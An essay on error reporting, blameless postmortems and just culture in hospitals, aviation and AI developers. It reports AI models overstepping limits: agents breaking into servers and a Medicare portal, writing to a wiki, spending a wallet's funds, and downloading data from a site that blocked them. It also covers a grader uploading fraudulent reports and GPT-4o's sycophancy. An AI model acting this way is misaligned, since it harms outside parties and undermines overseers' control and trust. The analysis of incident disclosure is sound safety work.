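Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. She concluded that the detected rate depended both on how many errors people made and on how willing they were to report them.

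Suppose one ward makes 100 errors and reports 40 of them, while another makes 200 and reports 10. Judging by reports, the second ward looks four times as safe, though it is twice as dangerous. If its manager earns praise for the low figure, the staff have another reason not to report. In one hospital study cited in *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported, although many were probably too minor to bother reporting.

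Eight units is a small sample, and a high count can also mean that a unit makes many errors. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a larger study, of 54 nursing teams in Belgium, that helps separate how many errors teams make from how willing they are to report them. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, while teams whose members felt safe to speak reported more. A falling count is therefore stronger evidence of fewer errors when a team talks openly about its mistakes.

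Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or question a superior without suffering for it. Psychological safety varies a great deal within one organisation. She told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that the differences arose in small groups of roughly four to 20 people and depended heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. A company can therefore have a good written policy and still have teams where nobody dares to use it.

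In a 2000 article, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed, but did not test, a theory of why most employees in an organisation may withhold what they know about problems. They called this organizational silence and argued that it often starts with managers who dislike bad news and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and provide few ways to send criticism upwards. Employees then compare experiences and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

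In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about times when they had kept a concern from their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Roughly a quarter said speaking up would be futile, and roughly a quarter feared punishment. In a 2010 Harvard Business Review article, James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison reported that futility was a more common reason for silence than fear of retribution. Both findings rely on self-reports, mostly about everyday concerns. Fear may well matter more when the concern could delay a product or embarrass an executive.

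### Matching the remedy to the cause

To counter diffusion of responsibility, a company needs to name one person for each type of hazard who must receive reports and decide what happens next. Employees then know whom to tell, and the named person cannot assume that the decision belongs to someone else. But witnesses may assume that this person already knows, so the company also has to tell staff to report hazards they think are already known.

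A fixed threshold for reporting can slow normalization, because staff then have to report an event even if the last five like it did no harm. NASA, however, based its O-ring erosion limit on an analysis of damage that had already occurred, and Thiokol's engineers proposed the 53°F limit only on the night before the Challenger launch. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of the O-rings in July 1985, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the manager who imposed it also regularly waived it. A company should set its threshold before the work starts, base it on what the design predicts, and let only someone outside the team relax it. To counter structural secrecy, the owner also needs the original evidence, any dissent, and similar reports from other teams.

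Some people don't report hazards because they think it would be futile, so developers should reply to every report with the decision and the reason for it. The Marshall branch chief wrote again after a year without an answer, but many people would have given up. A reply also lets the person who raised the concern correct any misunderstanding of it.

Protection from punishment addresses fear, and for some people it decides whether they speak at all. But a rule against retaliation doesn't help when an employee thinks another team is handling the problem, or has seen it so often that it looks normal. It also doesn't bring together facts scattered across several teams or give anyone a reason to expect an answer. It removes only part of the fear, because a company can forbid managers to fire or demote someone for reporting a hazard but can't stop colleagues from thinking of that person as difficult.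 How much that matters depends largely on how the immediate manager reacts to bad news.

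## How does a review without blame find causes, and when is punishment still right?

Fear keeps people from reporting hazards and distorts what they tell investigators after something has gone wrong. Software companies try to avoid this with the blameless postmortem, a written review that records what happened and why without accusing anyone. Google helped spread the practice through its books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.

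### From trigger to corrective action

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the first of these books, recommends that teams decide before any incident what will require a review. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any data loss, a slow recovery, intervention by an on-call engineer, and a fault that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a review. Setting the triggers in advance helps because the people involved in a failure have reasons to decide afterward that it was too small to write up.

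These triggers were designed for online services. OpenAI's June 27 alert would probably have met none of them, since no service was down, monitoring had worked, and the on-call staff let the test continue. AI developers need their own triggers, such as a model crossing a boundary it was supposed to stay within.

A follow-up chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a failure at Google. Staff were retiring a rack of servers and had to wipe its disks. The wipe succeeded but a later automated step failed, so they ran the process again to find out why. The list of machines to wipe was now empty, because the first run had already wiped them. The software treated the empty list as placing no limit on which machines to wipe, and within minutes it erased the disks of every Google machine of that kind worldwide. Few users noticed, because Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere, but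 reinstalling the machines took two days.

Reviewers of such a failure begin with a timeline. The one in Google's *Example Postmortem*, which describes an invented outage, runs almost minute by minute and names the person who took each main step. But its 15:34 entry records a tenfold calculation error without naming the person who made it. Another section of the postmortem lists where the team got lucky, so the record includes near misses too.

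Reviewers then work out what each person knew at the time. Google tells them to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and to find out why that information was wrong or incomplete. The engineer who ran the wipe twice was rerunning a failed process, which is an ordinary way to debug it. A review that stopped at the second run would miss both contributing causes Google identified: the software's handling of the empty list, and the lack of a strict enough limit on how many machines it could take offline at once.

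Each corrective action needs an owner, a priority and an end point that someone can check. Google's example of a bad action is to "make humans less error-prone". A better action is to add an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines disappears. Google's template has no column for a due date, but *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), written by Google employees, suggests getting each team to commit to a time frame. It reports that the most common failing in Google's thousands of postmortems was a lack of follow-up. Among unfinished actions, important ones had been open almost as long as trivial ones.

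After the disk failure, Google spent several weeks adding checks. A similar fault occurred three years later, but it spread more slowly and affected far fewer machines. Google also credits its postmortems with reducing outages overall, though it gives no figures.

### What fear does to the evidence

Logs can show that a test kept running, but not that the engineer on duty thought another team had already checked it. Reviewers can learn that only from the engineer.

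*Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital executives, describes a new staff member drawing blood early in the morning. She knows she must label the tubes at the bedside. The bright light annoys the patient, so she turns it off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she picks up someone else's tube by mistake. The patient later reacts badly to a transfusion of the wrong blood.

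Marx asks whether she would have told the same story if she could be disciplined for knowingly breaking a rule. She might have insisted that she followed the procedure and did not know how the mix-up happened. The hospital would then look for a fault in the laboratory and never learn why staff label tubes away from the bedside. At one US airline that Marx cites, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved someone knowingly violating company policy. If the airline punished every such violation, staff would have a reason to lie in most of its mishap investigations.

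AI developers record much of what their models do, so they probably lose less technical evidence than hospitals do when staff fear blame. But staff can still hide why they made the choices they did.

To protect such evidence, some organisations promise people that they won't be punished before asking them any questions. *Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) describes a European airline that uses recorded data to replay a puzzling flight with its crew, second by second. The airline agrees in advance not to open a disciplinary investigation once a crew has asked for a replay or been invited to one.

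### Where just culture draws the line

Few people who study accidents want to rule out punishment altogether. The psychologist James Reason argued that a "no-blame" culture is neither feasible nor desirable. A small share of unsafe acts are reckless or malicious, and employees themselves would lose faith in a system that excused them. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, offered a chart for deciding how much blame an act deserves. Its main steps are:

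1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage, and probably a matter for the police.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs, without a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, clear and correct, the act may have been reckless. If it was not, the organisation helped to cause the breach.
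4. Would a peer with similar training and experience have done the same? If so, blame is inappropriate. If not, poor training or inexperience may explain the error, and only if they don't does it count as possible negligence.

The last step is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston.

Marx, a lawyer by training, put more weight on what the person knew about the risk. He defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence as failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. He would discipline reckless people. Negligence is a harder case, because the threat of punishment can't deter someone who doesn't know they are taking a risk, though it might make people more careful in general. Marx thought experience in aviation and industrial safety favoured letting negligent people come forward. In a later interview with PSNet,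 a patient safety website, he added a third category, at-risk behaviour, for shortcuts that gradually increase the danger.

Marx also argued that the outcome should not decide the punishment. One Texas hospital used to give nurses points for medication errors, and a nurse with more than 55 points could be fired. An error that did no harm added five points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. A nurse who made an error while drunk could therefore keep their job if the patient was unharmed, while a careful nurse could be fired for a single fatal slip.

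Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has the more basic objection that charts of this kind do not settle who gets to draw the line. Managers usually draw it, and someone's rank can affect whether a response seems just. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019), a paper Dekker co-wrote, starts from different questions: who was hurt, what do they need, and who has to provide it? Under this approach, people account for a failure by explaining it and helping to repair the damage.

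### A hypothetical case: the on-call engineer

Suppose that an engineer is on call overnight while a company tests how well a new model can hack. An alert shows that the model's agents are scanning machines outside the test. The engineer traces the scanning to the test, decides that it can wait until morning and lets it run. By morning the agents have broken into another company's server. The engineer was sober, chose to let the test continue and did not intend the break-in. The verdict then depends on facts about the company's rules:

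| | No rule covers the situation | A rule exists but is unworkable | A rule exists and is easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer faced | No guidance on when to stop a test | An order to stop, but the only control shuts down every job in the cluster and needs a director, who is asleep | An order to stop, and a single command that does it |
| Did the engineer knowingly break a workable rule? | No | No | Yes, out of curiosity about how far the agents would get |
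| Would a competent peer have done the same? | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Verdict | Honest misjudgement | A breach that the company induced | Possible recklessness, so discipline may be right |

Reason and Marx could disagree about a slight variation on this case. Suppose the rule was easy to follow, and the engineer knew it applied but thought it overcautious for a hacking test, in which scanning is normal. On Reason's chart this is a possible reckless violation, because the engineer knowingly broke a workable rule, but by Marx's definition it isn't reckless, because the engineer saw no serious danger. I find Marx's answer more useful here, since the company needs to know that its staff don't take the rule seriously, and they are less likely to say so if they expect punishment for it.

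The substitution test is also easy to get wrong. Colleagues who know about the break-in will tend to think they would have stopped the test, so whoever asks them should describe only what the engineer could see that night. If every colleague would have let it run, the engineer is blameless, but the company has a bigger problem. NASA's engineers might all have passed the substitution test while accepting O-ring damage.

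### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tried just culture on a large scale, and the results in the United States are discouraging. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) combined a survey of 270 hospitals with public quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. Of the hospitals surveyed, 211 had adopted just culture. The study found no improvement in whether staff felt that their hospital responded to errors without punishment, and no link between adoption and quality ratings. More than half of the hospitals nevertheless thought that just culture had helped, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. Edwards thought that staff who reported their own errors in such a hostile environment would ruin their careers.

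Edwards did not measure how fully each hospital had put just culture into practice. Some hospitals treated it as a stand-alone programme and others as a set of principles for nurses, and union leaders at one hospital expected it to lead to more sanctions against staff. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, often hears that an organisation has a just culture but observes otherwise, partly because the personnel rules have not changed. Edwards's study is therefore good evidence that adopting the label achieves little, but weaker evidence about whether the practice itself works.

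But defenders of any failed programme can claim that people did it wrong, so they need to point to places where it worked. Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that, in Edwards's data, the 33 hospitals that rated the effect of just culture as strongly positive had somewhat better peer review of doctors' work, but those hospitals were grading themselves. A webcast by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016), featured a health system whose scores for non-punitive response had risen, but this is a single case, which the agency picked because it was a success.

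Blame is still a common worry. In the agency's 2007 results, *Composite-level Comparative Results*, 43% of answers about non-punitive response were positive, the lowest of 12 measures. In its 2024 survey, 64% of respondents thought leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The agency changed its questions between the two surveys, so the difference does not reliably measure progress.

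The best-known restorative programme is at Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in north-west England that runs mental health and community services. Before the programme, half of its clinical staff felt inhibited about discussing adverse events. From 2016 the trust replaced many disciplinary investigations with conversations among everyone affected by an incident. It also began suspending staff only when there was evidence of a threat, and removed judgemental language from its personnel policies.

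Kaur and colleagues found that disciplinary and suspension cases in two of the trust's units fell from 66 before the change to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. They estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million a year, or 1% of the trust's costs.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suspensions were bound to fall once the trust had largely stopped using them. The rise in reports includes years before the programme began, and Kaur and colleagues took it as a sign of openness because they assumed that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same. The study did not compare the trust with others or measure harm to patients. The researchers interviewed mostly managers, and two of the paper's five authors worked for the trust. Kaur and colleagues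 wrote that the researchers had no part in putting the programme into practice, but the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman describes Dekker as having agreed to help design it.

The financial estimate is especially shaky. Kaur and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the programme caused half of the savings they found. Most of those savings came from lower salary costs, which fell from £157 million to £143 million in the first year but rose to £154 million in the next.

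Later figures show a larger drop. Patient Safety Learning published a 2020 announcement that disciplinary investigations at Mersey Care had fallen by 85% and suspensions by 95%, even though the workforce had more than doubled. The announcement was promoting a course that Mersey Care runs with Northumbria University. NHS England (2021) was more cautious, reporting that the change was incomplete and that some parts of the trust had embraced it more than others. Mersey Care shows that a large employer can discipline far fewer people without any obvious collapse in standards, but it is still unknown whether its patients are safer.

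### What AI developers have published

AI developers have published a few reviews that resemble postmortems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post OpenAI published in May 2025, traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and this change weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

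Besides technical causes, the post describes the decision to launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trials with users went well, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. But the post does not identify who made the decision or explain why OpenAI gave the trials more weight than the testers' concerns. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that users in the trials had been more likely to return daily to the new version. If that is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to trust the trials, and its review should have discussed it.

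Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem covered three faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic explained the faults in detail and admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its privacy rules had made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations users complained about. The postmortem covers the company's processes but not its decisions, such as how staff weighed the growing complaints in August. That may be enough for a fault in the quality of a service.

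The 2026 disclosures about models trained on their own written reasoning concern safety more directly, but the organisational causes are harder to find here. When a failure resembles earlier ones, Google advises asking whether corrective actions take too long, whether new features are taking priority over repairs, and whether staff are patching over a more serious problem. Anthropic made this kind of error more than once, so its answers to those questions would be more informative than the share of training affected. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in has a similar gap. Both companies may have fuller private reviews.

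### Can leaders hide behind blamelessness?

Critics can fairly object that a rule against blame protects the people with the most power. One of Google's own examples shows how this could happen. An executive at a meeting about an outage says someone must have known it was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened. Google recommends steering the discussion towards whether there were "any warning signs we could have heeded". That keeps people talking, but it drops the question of who received the warning and had the authority to act on it.

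A review can answer that question without condemning anyone. It can record that a director approved a launch, what the testers had told the director, and the reasons the director gave. Leaving this out makes the review less accurate without making it more blameless. Even if reviews allowed more blame, it might not fall on leaders. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a worker who pointed out six times that a dangerous cargo was badly packed. The supervisor had it sent anyway, and the worker received fifteen fines, which the authorities later cancelled.

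The decision steps also fit executives poorly. The questions about procedures in Reason's chart suit pilots and engineers, but a director who decides not to monitor a test may break no rule, and directors at rival companies might well do the same. Marx's test works better because reviewers ask whether the director knew of a serious risk and disregarded it without good reason. Those reviewers should not report to the director. A board can also replace a leader for poor judgement, as it might after bad financial results, without treating an honest mistake as misconduct.

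### Reviews as evidence in court

Company lawyers may reasonably worry that a candid review will help someone sue. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, but several courts have held that this rule does not cover the investigation that led to the repair. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

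A company may be able to keep a review confidential by having its lawyers commission it. The lawyers will then want few people to read it, but Google advises sharing postmortems as widely as possible so that other teams can learn from them. Congress has reduced this conflict in some fields. Hospitals can send certain safety analyses to registered patient safety organisations without making them available to plaintiffs, and nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Those protections do not cover an AI developer's internal reviews.

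Openness does not always lead to more lawsuits. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the University of Michigan's health system began disclosing errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Other changes may have contributed, and a company whose servers an AI model has attacked is in a different position from patients who receive an apology and an offer of money. *Humanizing harm*, a paper on restorative responses to medical injuries, cites studies in which informal explanations did not reduce complaints and were sometimes associated with a higher risk of litigation.

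Google's rules on wording can limit the legal risk. A phrase such as "careless ignorance" helps a plaintiff without helping engineers understand the fault. If a company doesn't write the review at all, a court can still order it to produce the logs and the messages that staff sent during the incident, and the company will have no record that it understood the problem and fixed it.

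## How does incident and near-miss reporting work, and when do people use it?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, is the best-known system for collecting warnings before a failure forces a review.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the way into Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots elsewhere, according to the reporting system's monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026).

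### What happens to a pilot's report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, created and funds the programme, but NASA receives the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, while NASA cannot. The FAA recognized that these powers would discourage people from trusting a programme it ran itself, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

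FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how the system handles a report:

1. Someone fills in a form, on paper or online. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all report, and so can anyone else. One part of the form, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes and accidents, with the names still on them, to the authorities.
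3. If a report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, the analysts remove the identifying details and send an alert to the organisation responsible.
4. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to ask questions.
5. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes details that could identify anyone named in the report, and destroys the original.

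The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. In 2021 the FAA wrote that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, events that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone with another violation on record in the previous five years.

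The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time, so a pilot who has made an honest mistake has a selfish reason to report it quickly, even if nobody else seems to have noticed. A pilot who knowingly broke a rule gets no waiver, which is roughly the distinction just culture makes between honest mistakes and knowing violations.

### How lessons get back to pilots

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the first years, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of those, controllers sent 266, and mechanics sent 260.

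In the same month, NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on them. But after a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, even though the area already met the standards. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction.

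Most reports lead to no alert, but people can still learn from them. The newsletter prints excerpts on topics such as icing and time pressure, and anyone can search a public database of anonymous accounts. NASA also credits the system with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight.

NASA concedes that nobody can know how many crashes this reporting has prevented. It also does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* cautions. Because reporting is voluntary, a change in the number of reports may have nothing to do with safety. When reports to a separate programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell in 2025, the foundation warned that employees might be taking part less, AIN (2025) reported. Nobody knows what share of near misses pilots report, so the 10,000 reports a month could cover most near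 misses or a small fraction.

### What hospitals miss

Reviewers from the US health department's inspector general have estimated that share for hospitals. They looked for harm in the records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded that harm.

HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that these systems captured 14% of harmful events. Every hospital reviewed had a reporting system, and administrators said they relied heavily on it. Staff did not consider 61% of the harmful events reportable, and they did not report the other 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind.

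The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and got a more encouraging result, published in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025). Of 266 harm events, the hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The reviewers could not tell whether the hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

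Hospitals may have improved their systems for capturing and reporting harm, as TechTarget inferred from the fall in missed events from 86% to 49%, but the fall doesn't mean that staff report more. The 2012 figure covered incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure also counted other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%.

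Hospitals missed these events mostly because of how they defined harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, because they were known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's disease, and 16% did not meet the hospital's criteria. Several hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death. Staff agreed that they should have captured 8% of the missed events.

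The hospitals rarely mentioned fear in these answers, but an employee who had kept quiet out of fear would probably not tell the hospital. Even so, immunity would do little to encourage a report from a nurse who thinks a bad reaction to surgery is normal. NASA's engineers similarly came to see O-ring damage as normal once they had learned to expect it. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture events that caused serious harm than those that caused temporary harm.

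Reporting also achieved little when it happened. Of 48 captured events on which the reviewers had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 events they were legally required to report externally. Staff who see few results from their reports have a reason to stop reporting.

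### Six teams and one fault

A low rate of reporting does more damage when the fault is spread across teams. Suppose that six teams at an AI developer each see one sign of the same fault, and that an analyst recognizes the pattern after three reports. If each team reports with probability p, the chance that at least three do so is

P = Σ C(6, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 3 to k = 6,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k teams out of six.

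| Teams that report | Chance if p = 0.1 | Chance if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 × 0.1³ × 0.9³ = 1.46% | 20 × 0.6³ × 0.4³ = 27.6% |
| 4 | 15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² = 0.12% | 15 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4² = 31.1% |
| 5 | 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 = 0.005% | 6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 = 18.7% |
| 6 | 0.1⁶ = 0.0001% | 0.6⁶ = 4.7% |
| At least 3 | about 1.6% | about 82% |

A sixfold increase in reporting makes the analyst about 50 times as likely to recognize the pattern. The lower rate is plausible, since it is close to the 14% that hospitals captured in the 2012 review.

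The chance also rises if the analyst needs fewer reports to recognize the pattern. With p still at 0.1, it is 11% if the analyst needs two reports and 47% if one is enough. This is a reason to give the job to people who know the work well, as NASA does.

The calculation assumes that the teams report independently, but their decisions are often linked, as are those of witnesses to an emergency. A manager's request could prompt all of them to report at once. In the extreme case, either all six report or none does, and the chance of recognizing the pattern is p. That chance is higher than under independence when reporting is rare (10% instead of 1.6%) and lower when it is common (60% instead of 82%).

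The example also assumes that every report reaches the same analyst, which did not happen with the three sightings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published rules for reporting its models' misbehaviour after outsiders exposed a case it had not disclosed. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

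On September 16 the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, described how the process works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. They then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
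| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

If an employee thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled, they can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. It may hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to let another organisation fix a flaw first. All of this is voluntary. Published cases can carry a severity rating, and OpenAI has rated some "critical".

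By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that most had occurred in May or June but that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The four cases it added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September.

OpenAI rated two of the four as critical. In one of those, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical, but it continued. Another model grading the work marked some of the resulting answers as correct, so training could have reinforced the behaviour. In a case not rated critical, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it without permission, after reasoning that the funds were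 "effectively abandoned".

The publication targets do little to shorten the longest delays, because they apply only after somebody notices the behaviour. OpenAI didn't discover the June 26 wallet case until September, but a case from October 6, in which a model used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, was on the disclosure page within ten days. The wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in will probably shorten the delays more than any publication deadline. In this respect OpenAI resembles the hospitals in the 2025 review, where records and monitoring found most of the captured harm.

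The framework is also weakest for outsiders whose systems a model has entered. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). Such cases generally go on OpenAI's slowest track. Delaying publication makes sense because a public description of a hole in somebody's website could help attackers, but the owner still needs a prompt private warning to close the hole. A target for telling affected parties, separate from the targets for telling the public, would deal with this.

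Publishing even minor cases together makes patterns easier to see. The first six disclosures include two incidents, in October 2025 and January 2026, in which models tried to obtain citations or search results by putting files on public hosting services without asking. In a separate case, cooperating agents uploaded a workbook for other agents to fetch, despite instructions to use only local files. Each case looks minor on its own, but together with the posts on the German wiki, they suggest that OpenAI's agents tended to use the public internet as storage.

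But the framework covers model behavior, and many unsafe practices are things people do. If a team accidentally gave reward code access to a model's reasoning, or decided to leave a test unmonitored, the case probably wouldn't qualify because no model would have disobeyed anyone. Staff can presumably report such cases in other ways, but OpenAI has not promised to publish them by any deadline.

### What other developers record and share

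Other large developers do not appear to publish a running list like OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google have disclosed faults, including the training errors described earlier, in long reports on particular models. These reports can be more detailed than OpenAI's short case descriptions, but they come out when the company has a model to write about, which may be long after the event. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

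Developers also share some information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share or whether they tell each other about their own mistakes.

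Public databases of AI incidents also exist, but they rely mostly on information that is already public. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argued that this leaves out the evidence investigators most need, such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. They proposed that developers keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used, and give investigators these records and access to the system on request.

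Investigators would look for three types of cause in this material. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task and the agent's surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent understood the situation or decided what to do. In the hospital data case, a grader that accepted some of the answers would be a system factor, and live internet access would be a contextual factor. The agent's decision to continue after questioning the ethics of its actions would be a cognitive error.

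This is a sensible way to study an agent, but it needs an addition for faults that involve many people. The aviation accident classification scheme that inspired Ezell and colleagues also has levels for unsafe supervision and for the organisation's own practices. An incident record that includes those levels would show who had seen the behaviour before, whom they told, and who let the test continue, which logs of what the model did can't show.

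### Would aviation's system work for AI developers?

Lessons from one AI developer can often help another, as they do among airlines, which share the same airspace. Anthropic and OpenAI each accidentally trained models on the models' own reasoning. A short warning from one company to check what the reward code receives might have spared the other some trouble, without revealing anything about how either builds its models. OpenAI's disclosures are further evidence that a company can describe what a model did without revealing valuable secrets.

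Some lessons are hard to share safely. The exact method an agent used to escape a sandbox could help an attacker, and the details of a training environment could help a competitor. A partial solution may be to follow NASA, which sends its alerts first to the organisation that can fix the problem. A rival developer usually needs to know only what kind of failure to look for.

AI developers are further from a shared vocabulary for incidents. NASA's analysts code reports with a single taxonomy, while the inspector general found hospitals using such different and narrow definitions of harm that it asked federal agencies to help align them. AI developers are more like the hospitals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. OpenAI instead reports misalignment, which can include a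 model inventing data in a test that harms nobody. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The German wiki case did not fit neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If each company uses its own definitions, nobody can compare their counts, and the company with the broadest definition will look the most dangerous.

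Engineers at AI developers also lack aviation's incentive to report. They hold no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would not benefit them. A company could offer something similar by promising not to discipline anyone who reports their own honest mistake within ten days.

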